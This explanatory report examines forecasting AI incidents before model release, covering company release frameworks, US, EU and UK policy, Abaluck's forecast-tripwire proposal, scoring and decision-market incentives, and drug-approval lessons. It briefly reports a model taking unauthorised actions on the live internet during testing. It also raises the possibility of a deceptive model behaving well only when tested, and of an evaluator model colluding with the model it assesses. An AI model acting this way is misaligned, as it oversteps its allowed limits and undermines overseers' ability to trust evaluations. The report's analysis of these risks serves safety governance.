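# Forecasting post-deployment incidents as an input to AI model release decisions

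## What does it mean to forecast a model's incidents before release?

Companies that build large AI models test each new model, then decide whether to release it, to whom, and under what limits. A pre-release incident forecast is a prediction, made before that decision, of how often the model will misbehave, how often people will use it to do damage, and how much damage will follow. Insurers make similar forecasts about claims, and drug regulators about side effects, but the practice is new in AI. Under the company policies behind releases in late 2026, the decision depends mostly on what a model can do and how good its safeguards are, and only loosely on how many incidents anyone expects.

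A case from 2026 shows what there is to forecast. In April Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a new model, Mythos, but kept it from the public on the ground that it was too great a threat to cybersecurity, as Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) recounts. Imagine someone at Anthropic that month asking for a forecast of the first year after a public release. Three different quantities would fit the request:

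- The misbehaviour rate: how often, per conversation or per turn, Mythos would produce some defined unwanted output or action, such as working code for breaking into a company's network.
- The number of recorded incidents, meaning events in which Mythos contributed to harm or nearly did, and which somebody wrote down in a database, a news story or a report to a regulator.
- The harm itself: the money stolen, the hospital systems locked, whether or not anyone ever traced the damage to Mythos.

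### From behaviour to a recorded incident

A chain of steps connects these quantities: the model produces the output, a user acts on it, the action does damage, somebody notices the damage and that an AI model contributed to it, and somebody reports it. Each step has its own probability, and most of those probabilities are not properties of the model.

Suppose a model has 100 million conversations in a year and gives usable help with an attack in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 in total. One user in twenty acts on the help (50 attempts), one attempt in five succeeds (10 break-ins), investigators trace four of the ten break-ins to the model, and two of those four reach a public record. A forecaster who correctly predicted the misbehaviour rate of one in 100,000 could not tell from that rate alone whether to expect two recorded incidents or two hundred. If investigators traced eight of the ten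 break-ins instead of four, the record would show four incidents instead of two, with no change in harm. If the developer halved the misbehaviour rate while use of the model grew fourfold, harm would double. Analysts use the word "exposure" for the number of people, conversations or uses in which a given harm could occur, which is the quantity that grew fourfold here.

The chain from misbehaviour to incident can be shorter when a model works as an agent, operating software by itself, because no user has to act on its output. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In such a case the misbehaviour is already most of the incident, so a good estimate of the misbehaviour rate helps a forecaster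 far more than it would for, say, advice on writing fraudulent emails.

Misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, is especially hard to forecast before release. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the problem into three parts: plausibility (whether the system can do the harmful thing at all), performance (how well it does it compared with other methods) and observed use (whether people do it in practice). Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, provides evidence about plausibility, while benchmarks and experiments provide evidence about performance. But nobody has yet used the new model in the wild, so a forecaster has to rely on observed use of older systems and guess at the skills, resources and intentions of potential misusers. Even after release, the evidence is likely to understate misuse because people try to hide it. Goldstein and Sastry also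 point out that a better prompt or an added tool can bring out an ability that testers had concluded was absent.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn much of the chain into arithmetic. For each route of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. What AI adds is the difference between this product with the model's help and without it. A capability test mostly informs P. It has little to say about N, which depends on how many attackers there are and how easily they can get at the model, or about h, which depends a good deal on the victims. Anterola and colleagues are frank that the values they plug in for cyberattacks are illustrative guesses of their own, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support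 a number.

Their cyber figures also give a rough idea of how much harm can go unrecorded. In 2024 the FBI's internet crime complaint centre logged 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The ratio between the two figures is not a reporting rate, because the first comes from complaints to a single US agency and the second is global and includes spending on defence. Still, the logged losses are only about a sixth of even the bottom of that interval, although victims of these crimes often know that they have lost money. Recording such a crime as an AI incident would also require finding out whether an AI model had helped the criminal.

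*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists several reasons why some risks appear only after release. Testers cannot reproduce every other system the model will interact with, and some harms take a long time to develop. Users and researchers find new ways to extend a released model, for instance by connecting it to tools, and developers ship updates. A deceptive model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave as the testers want. A forecast for the first year therefore has to cover the model as it changes during that year, which is harder than forecasting incidents for the tested version alone.

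### What companies check before a release

A release gate is a decision point at which a developer releases, restricts, delays or withholds a model according to stated criteria. The largest developers publish their criteria, which broadly require them to find out whether the model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, to show that the safeguards suffice. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR, an independent evaluator, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies.

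OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company decides whether to deploy a model. It covers severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and sorts models into tiers by capability. In cyber offence, a Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Tier 3 model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Before deployment, OpenAI uses tests as proxies for these abilities, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

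OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model, though its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. But OpenAI sets no number for either severity or probability in its passage on accepting risk, and whether a model has crossed a threshold is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding, which is the nearest thing to a checkable prediction.

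OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains in use alongside this one. When OpenAI (2023) introduced it, the company described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. The corresponding sentence in version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions tracking and preparing but no longer forecasting. Version 2 also loosened the conditions for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. This is its most important objection for forecasting, because without a stated level nobody can show afterwards that the safeguards did worse than promised.

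Anthropic's gate has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. At that threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Read literally, this is a claim about a change in probability. But Anthropic presents this standard as a recommendation for the whole industry and writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. The company does require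 itself to report periodically on overall risk, including whether the benefits justify it.

For example, the headline claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are that expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is "low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Both are forecasts, but they lack the numbers needed to check them.

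Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a forecast. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, sets the cyber threshold at enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues call this an outcome threshold, unlike OpenAI's capability thresholds, and note that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold before it crosses Google's. They also found that Anthropic's policy had dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Anthropic held back Mythos over cybersecurity two months later, so that decision seems to have been based on judgement rather than on a listed threshold.

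Developers have a decent reason to base release gates on capability, because they can measure it in-house in the weeks before release, while the number of incidents depends on what people outside the company do later. But a capability finding doesn't account for exposure, and the same capability can lead to very different amounts of harm depending on who gets access.

### What governments require

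In the United States, developers do not need federal approval to release a model. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, summarised in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), after concerns over Mythos, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. The order must not be read as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a passage quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking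 Government Review of AI Models*. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what it measured. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29 is also voluntary, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026).

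State laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Britain has no plans to mandate testing either. On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, warning that it could lead to Britain losing access to foreign models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

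The European Union has gone furthest of these towards a duty to forecast. Its AI Act sets binding obligations on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026), and enforcement for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026). Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Signatories to its safety and security chapter undertake to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, in words or numbers. As an example of what compliance can look like, OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its public summary under the Code, states that the company makes such estimates but gives no figures.

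Some proposals to go further come from inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines US legislation that would include risk assessment, testing and auditing.

### The options at the gate

A developer at a release gate has more choices than yes and no.

- Full release: anyone can use the model, or in the case of open weights, download it.
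- Staged release: selected partners get the model first and the public later. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have done this, Axios reported. The US order fits the same sequence, with government review before the partners, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* sets out.
- Restricted access: the developer limits who may use the model or what it will do. Anthropic runs filters against weapons requests, for example, with exemptions for trusted users.
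- Delay: on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up, as reported by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- Withholding: the developer keeps the model from the public with no date for release, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

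Each release option changes exposure, so each needs its own forecast. The question "How many incidents will Mythos cause?" can't be answered without specifying whether Anthropic offers it to everyone or to forty vetted security firms. Only a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if a stated action is taken, helps with a release decision. Anterola and colleagues account for the differences between options with a multiplier on the harm AI enables. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, below 1 for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for open weights.

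Open weights differ from everything else on the list because the developer cannot take them back. Once people have copies of the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, they can retrain the model, remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools. With a hosted model, a developer who has forecast badly can still block particular users, cap their usage, switch off features, forbid certain applications or shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues call these measures deployment corrections and say they are largely unenforceable for open models. Underestimating harm is therefore much more serious when the release is open, and the forecast ought to meet a higher standard.

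### How to score a forecast

Testing a forecaster's accuracy requires a question with a definite answer, such as "Within 90 days of release, will a named public database list an incident in which this model helped someone break into a computer system?" Resolving the question means settling its answer by a rule fixed in advance, in this case by checking the database on day 90. A forecast of "very unlikely" can't be tested this way because no outcome would show it to be wrong. A forecast conditional on release can't be tested either if the developer withholds the model.

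The forecaster next needs the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past cases. If the event followed four of the last twenty releases, a forecaster with no other information should forecast a 20% chance. Base rates are difficult to establish in AI because a model that can do things its predecessors could not may have no comparable past cases.

Suppose that four forecasters each give probabilities of an event for five new releases, and that the event follows only the fourth release. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for the fourth release gives a squared difference of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and a forecast of 10% for any of the others gives (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

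| Approach | Forecasts for releases 1 to 5 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Singles out the right release | 10%, 10%, 10%, 70%, 10% | 0.026 |
| Always gives the base rate | 20% each time | 0.16 |
| Always says 50% | 50% each time | 0.25 |
| Singles out the wrong release | 10%, 10%, 70%, 10%, 10% | 0.266 |

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for someone who knows nothing. The confident forecaster who picked the wrong release scored worse than 0.25.

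Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. The base-rate forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated because it gives every release a 20% chance and the event followed one release in five, though five cases are far too few to establish calibration in practice. But because its forecast is the same for every model, it doesn't help a developer decide which one to hold back. A gate needs calibrated forecasts that are also higher for dangerous releases than for harmless ones.

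The Brier score is poor at separating good forecasters of rare events from bad ones. Suppose a catastrophe follows one release in a thousand. A forecaster who always says 0% will average a score of 0.001, and one who knows the true rate and always says 0.1% will average 0.000999. It would take an enormous number of releases to tell them apart by their scores, even though a developer would want to hear from the second forecaster before a release.

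## How would a forecast decide whether a model is released?

Under the policies in force in late 2026, a developer can release a model without anyone estimating the probability of an incident. In June, the economist Jason Abaluck proposed using such estimates to trigger government intervention, in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). He leaves some of the hardest parts of the proposal for later in this short note, but he specifies who would make the forecasts, what information the forecasters would see, and what would happen if the estimated probability were too high.

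### A tripwire made of forecasts

The scheme would work like this:

1. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, builds several forecasting systems on top of existing frontier models. Abaluck calls these systems evaluators.
2. Every frontier developer gives the evaluators read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes.
3. Each evaluator independently estimates the probability of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the developer carries on with its current plans.
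4. The agency follows the estimates on a dashboard and combines them into one headline figure, using a rule it has fixed in advance.
5. If the figure crosses a threshold, the developer pauses work on more advanced models while people carry out an extensive audit.
6. The developer resumes once the forecast probability of disaster, given that it resumes, has fallen for a fixed period.

Abaluck objects to relying on capability tests because they may measure the wrong ability, or may detect the right one only after the dangerous step has happened. An evaluator that reads a company's research notes could raise its risk estimate while the model is still in training. He wants AI systems to make these forecasts because they can update often and cover events that too few people would bet on. They still forecast worse than the best people, so he would first validate them against human forecasters and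 supplement them with slower human forecasts until they catch up.

Because a model built by one company would be reading another company's code, Abaluck would run the evaluators in sealed environments that output only probabilities and a confidential explanation for the regulator. He worries that an evaluator might collude with the model it is assessing, so he would use evaluators from several origins and not tell developers which ones. Companies that deliberately hid information would face penalties up to criminal liability. The largest developers would need authorisation for any training run or deployment above a set level of forecast risk. This would presumably take a new law in the United States, where government review is voluntary.

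The rule for resuming could keep a developer waiting for a long time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of having a given model in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause stops the training but leaves the existing models in use. The forecast will fall only if somebody makes progress on safety, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the rules allow, and a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17 months to close the gap. That figure is only illustrative, because Gan built the scenario on another group's judgements, but it is longer than the year or so a rival would need to catch up, according to the estimate Gan uses.

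### What each question has to fix

Abaluck wants every question to be as exact as a contract on a betting site such as Polymarket or Kalshi. He lists five parts the forecaster must specify and illustrates them with a hypothetical model, GPT-7.

| Part | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards such as customer screening |
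| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Horizon | By June 1, 2029 |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

The condition specifies one release option, so releasing GPT-7 with the safeguards would be a separate question. People could look up the horizon, the scope and the death toll in June 2029. The causal role is much harder to settle. It depends on whether the attackers would have succeeded with a rival's model or a good library instead, and Abaluck does not say who would decide that.

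Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, would probably reject the question for that reason. They want AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropists to fund prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and observers read the price as a probability. In current markets on AI's effects, traders learn little from prices because few people trade, and few people trade because the markets are so poor. A sponsor could help by paying traders who improve the market, while those traders still risked their own money on being right. They propose contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and on the capabilities of AI models, but not on incidents.

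Their tests for a good contract help explain why incident contracts would be difficult. Anyone must be able to check the outcome. Their example of a bad question is whether AI will have "caused" sales of Cheerios to double by 2030, since nobody can observe the same years without AI. The data must also keep being published in the same form, which rules out a contract that depends on one company's voluntary disclosures. Enough people must care about the answer to trade on it. Finally, no trader should be able to change the outcome. This is harder to ensure for incidents than for national employment figures, because one person can cause an incident. A trader whose contracts pay out if a particular model is used in a break-in would have a reason to attempt one.

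Markets are even less useful for the worst outcomes, because nobody would collect on a contract about human extinction. In Abaluck's proposal, evaluators would use public market prices as one input, and developers could run internal markets in which employees trade with money the company gives them.

### Where to put the threshold

The largest gap in the proposal is the lack of a specific risk level for the tripwire. Abaluck writes that an extinction risk above 10% within the next year would require immediate action, but he offers 10% as a level that is clearly too high and leaves the right level to a separate analysis.

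AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* prefers a regime in which outside assessors would have to judge each company's existential risk to be below 1% a month, though it concedes that this regime may be hard to run competently. By Gan's conversion, a hazard of 1% a month comes to 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, over a year. A company that stayed at the monthly limit all year would therefore run about the risk that Abaluck treats as an emergency, and every other company would be allowed the same risk.

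Developers' own policies offer little guidance on where to set a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but that doesn't determine what the thresholds should be.

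Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest single risk on the dashboard, but that figure would leave out the combined risk. Under a 1% tripwire, a model with five independent risks of 0.9% each would pass, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.4%.

### A gate with numbers in it

A developer can find a threshold by working backwards from costs and benefits. In an example with invented figures, a developer has three options for a new model, and a severe incident would cost $10 billion.

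| Option | Forecast risk of a severe incident | Expected loss | Benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 2% | $200 million | $150 million | −$50 million |
| Restricted release | 0.5% | $50 million | $110 million | +$60 million |
| Delay | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Restricted release wins. Now suppose the forecaster overstated both risks by the same factor, k. Full release overtakes restricted release only if

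150 − 200/k > 110 − 50/k

which requires k to be greater than 3.75. If the forecaster instead understated the risks, restricted release stays ahead of delay until the true risks are 2.2 times the forecast. So the developer makes the right choice if the true risks lie anywhere between about a quarter of the forecast and a little over double. A forecast need only be accurate enough to rank the options, which is a much lower standard than getting the probabilities right.

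The decision is more sensitive to errors that affect only one option. If the true risk of full release is below 0.9% and the 0.5% for restricted release is correct, full release is the better choice. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate the difference between the two risks accurately. Restricting access gives up $40 million in benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. This difference may be easier to estimate than either risk alone, because both options involve the same model and the same outside world.

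The break-even risk for each option is its benefit divided by the cost of the incident, here 1.5% for full release and 1.1% for restricted release. A tripwire at 1% would have stopped the full release and let the restricted one through, while a tripwire at 3% would have allowed both. If the incident would cost $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, however, the break-even risk for full release drops to 0.0015%, or about one in 67,000. No forecaster has a track record showing that they can distinguish a risk that small from one ten times larger. The low standard of accuracy therefore applies to severe but bounded incidents, not to the disasters Abaluck has in mind.

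Assigning a value of zero to delay is also a simplification. Delay has some value because it gives testers more time, but the same harm may still happen if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime.

### Forecasts that stop a release, and warnings that work

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 4% chance of causing a severe incident within a year, and the developer withholds the model because the tripwire is at 1%. Nobody can then score the forecast, because the model was never released. Over time this distorts the evaluator's record, since only forecasts below 1% are scored and every alarm, sound or false, is left out. An evaluator can therefore keep overstating risks indefinitely without its record showing it, whereas one that understates them will eventually have an incident on its record.

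Abaluck's remedy is to score the evaluators' forecasts of other outcomes: when companies will release their next models, how unreleased models will do on benchmarks, and how many security incidents short of disaster will occur. These outcomes can be observed often enough to test calibration and to show whether inside access gives the evaluators any advantage over outsiders. That should weed out bad forecasters, though a good record on release dates is weak evidence of skill at forecasting pandemics. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) formalizes this idea by having experts forecast observable proxies for the consequences of each action. Their scores then no longer depend on which action the decision maker takes, but someone still has to show that the proxies track the harm.

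A forecaster whose warning prompts a fix can get an undeservedly bad score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that criminals will use a new model to break into a hospital network this year. The developer reads the reasoning, closes the loophole and releases the model, and no break-in follows. The forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09, while a colleague who said 1% without examining the model gets 0.0001. A developer that used these scores to choose which forecaster to keep would lose the one whose warning led to the fix.

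Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing the safeguards into the condition, as Abaluck does for GPT-7. The 30% then applies only to a release without the fix. When the developer makes the fix, that question no longer applies, and the forecaster gives a new probability for the repaired model, which will be scored fairly. This protects the forecaster's record, but the original warning becomes another forecast that nobody can score. The developer can still get a little evidence by keeping the old version in a sealed test environment and letting testers try the attack. If they succeed, the loophole was real, though that does not show that criminals would have found it.

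### The risk given release and the risk from release

Developers tend to release the models that look safe, so a correct forecast of "the risk if this model is released" can mislead the person deciding. Suppose 80 of every 100 new models are sound and carry a 0.5% risk of a severe incident, while 20 have a hidden flaw and carry an 8% risk. If developers released all 100, the average risk would be 2%. But final tests catch 15 of the 20 flawed models, and developers hold those back. Among the 85 released models, the average risk is 0.94%.

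A forecast of 0.94% made before the final tests is correct for the models that go on to be released, but a developer who skips the tests because of it takes on a risk of 2%. In the gate above, full release would then appear to gain $56 million but have an expected loss of $50 million.

Conditional forecasts can also overstate how much safeguards would lower the risk. Abaluck's GPT-7 question assumes that OpenAI releases the model without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. A company that did so would probably be careless in other ways too, so part of the forecast probability would reflect general carelessness, which adding the safeguards would not fix. Abaluck grants that forecasts of how each intervention would change the risk matter more for decisions, but he thinks they depend too heavily on the details of the intervention. He thinks conditional forecasts can show that some action is necessary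 without showing which action to take.

People have argued about this problem for years in discussions of decision markets. A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each option. Traders bet on what will happen under each option, the decision maker looks at the prices and picks one, and the organiser refunds all bets on the others. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Robin Hanson traces the idea to his 1999 article. He calls governing by such markets "futarchy".

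The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues against futarchy with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher market price, pay $1 for heads, and refund the bets on the other coin. Anyone who wants heads should flip A. But traders should pay more for B, because if someone discovers before the market closes that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will be flipped instead, and the bets on B will be refunded. According to a later post by Dynomight, which Hanson quotes, Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders. They bid B far above A, even though they all knew that A had the better chance of landing heads. Prices corrected only after Bailey revealed, before the market closed,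 which kind of coin B was.

Hanson agrees that the prices in these cases are badly wrong, and blames new information that arrives after traders set the prices but before someone decides. Without that information, the distortion disappears. In *Decision Selection Bias* he recommends letting people with inside information trade and making the moment of decision clear to everyone. If the date is uncertain, the organiser can open a new market at each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

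This is good advice for a release gate. The developer should get the forecast after the last test, decide immediately, and discard any forecast that predates an important result. Abaluck's read-only access also helps, because it lets the evaluators see what the developer sees. But none of this gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

### Why honest forecasts need some randomness

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two programmers. The markets give programmer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and programmer B an 80% chance. One trader thinks A's chance is really 70% and agrees with the market about B. If the trader honestly raises A's estimate to 70%, the manager still hires B, and the trader earns nothing. The trader earns more by also pushing B's estimate below 70%. The manager then hires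 A, the worse programmer, and the trader is paid for correcting the market's estimate of A.

Forecasters at a release gate could face the same temptation. A forecaster who learns that restricted release is safer than others think will profit from this knowledge only if the developer chooses restricted release. That gives the forecaster a motive to exaggerate the danger of full release.

Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal treatment of decisions based on expert forecasts, according to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). They showed that if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every trader in a decision market. Chen and colleagues extended the result by showing that honest forecasting is reliably the best strategy only if every option, including those that look bad, has some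 chance of being selected.

If an option has no chance of being selected, nobody will observe its outcome. Two forecasters who disagree only about that option would therefore have the same expected payment for any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

To remedy this, the decision maker can choose by lottery, with the odds heavily in favour of the best option, and divide each forecaster's score by the probability of the option that comes up. Suppose the developer in the invented gate gives restricted release a 90% chance, and full release and delay 5% each. If full release comes up, scores for forecasts about it are multiplied by 20. This exactly offsets the one-in-20 chance of that option being chosen, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't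 need to know the odds, as long as they trust that every option has a chance.

In the invented gate, the lottery would lower the expected value of the decision from $60 million to $51.5 million, before paying the forecasters. At a 1% chance, their payments are multiplied by 100, and the most that the decision maker might owe grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. A company might accept these costs for an ordinary product, but it is hard to imagine a regulator giving a 5% chance of release to a model that it thinks could help someone kill a million people. Chen and colleagues admit that even for the manager hiring programmers, committing to a lottery is "simply not credible behavior". They also assume that forecasters have no stake in the decision beyond their scores, which is hardly true of a developer's own staff.

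Hanson's less demanding suggestion, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that would otherwise have been accepted. A developer would occasionally hold back a model that had passed, which is far less dangerous than occasionally releasing one that had failed. But Hanson expects this to correct only the estimates of what happens when a change is rejected, and a release decision depends mainly on estimates of what would happen after release.

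### Staged release as a substitute

Developers already release models in stages, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for doing so. It models a regulator and a company that learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use may do irreversible damage, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and may receive a larger share of the gains or bear a smaller share of the harm than the rest of society. The regulator's best policy in this model is to cap how far the company can expand in each period and adjust the cap as information arrives.

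Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the biased preferences in their model. Roughly, a company that profits from speed goes slower than the cap only when it sees value in waiting for more information, and then its caution also benefits everyone else. Under some further assumptions, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator will still want to follow later. A lottery is harder to stick to, because a regulator who drew "full release" for a dangerous model would want to draw again.

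Under staged release, forecasters can be scored on what happens at each stage. This does not make them honest in the way a lottery would, because the developer still looks at the forecasts before deciding on the next stage. Early users also differ from later ones. A vetted security firm with access to Mythos is unlikely to use it for a ransomware attack on a hospital, so a month without incidents among such firms is poor evidence of what would happen after release to the general public.

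A developer could restore some of the randomness by giving a new model to a random 1% of its customers and comparing them with the rest. This would measure how the model changes common outcomes, such as complaints about fraud, without the distortion that comes from releasing only models that look safe. It would provide very little evidence about a rare disaster. If full release carries a 2% risk of a severe incident, and risk rises in proportion to the number of users, the trial would produce the incident about once in 5,000 attempts. If the risk were 10%, it would do so once in 1,000. Nearly every trial would go smoothly in either case. The assumption of proportionality is also generous, because a determined attacker can open a hundred accounts. Staged release is a reasonable substitute for a lottery when the harm is common and the developer picks the early users at random, but a weak one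 when the harm is rare and severe.

### The GPT-4 forecasters

OpenAI tried something similar before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the company asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect "acceleration risk". This was the risk that developers would race each other, let safety standards slip, spread bad norms and develop advanced AI sooner. The forecasts were about rivals' behaviour, not incidents involving GPT-4, but they predicted outcomes for different release options, which is what a release gate needs.

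OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing the model more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI released the model without the further delay, and did not explain why or say whether the forecasts influenced the launch date. On publicity, it answered that recent releases had shown the limits of a quiet approach, particularly for new capabilities that are easy to access. It described its approach to forecasting acceleration as "still experimental".

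Nobody can now check whether the forecasters were right, because OpenAI didn't publish their probabilities or name the indicators they had predicted. Even with that information, the full prediction couldn't be checked, since it compared a release in March with one in September, and the September release never happened. Competitors released rival models in the following months, but that doesn't show whether they would have moved more slowly if OpenAI had waited. OpenAI could easily have made half of the comparison checkable by publishing the forecast for the March release on launch day, such as how many rival models would match GPT-4 within a year, along with a rule for counting them.

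## What does drug approval show about predicting harm in advance?

Drug regulators have spent decades deciding whether to approve products before all their harms are known. Unlike OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasters, they have left records that outsiders can check. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision. It has traditionally asked for at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, though companies increasingly use faster routes that often allow fewer and shorter trials. After approval, the FDA can require further studies, and it continues to collect reports of side effects.

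### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug during its trials, and the drug causes liver failure in one user out of 10,000. There is a 74% chance that nobody in the trials gets it. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will get liver failure. As a rule of thumb, when a side effect has not appeared among n patients, one can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n, or one in 1,000 for these trials.

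Larger trials would solve only part of the problem. Daluwatte, Schotland and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs*, point out that doctors also prescribe a drug to people the trials excluded, including those who have other illnesses or take other medicines. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, had been approved for decades before anyone found that carriers of one gene variant run a much higher risk of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction.

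The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval. In 2017 it received more than 1.8 million reports of suspected side effects, about 907,000 of them serious and over 164,000 involving a death. Reporting is biased, and staff have to review cases by hand to check whether they are valid. In *Crowdsourcing Clinical Trials*, Darrow calls this arrangement a serious ethical flaw because the public tests new drugs without knowing it.

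### How often approved drugs turn out worse than expected

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted three kinds of safety event: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and safety communications (public alerts). They found 123 events, only three of them withdrawals, affecting 71 drugs (32%). Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

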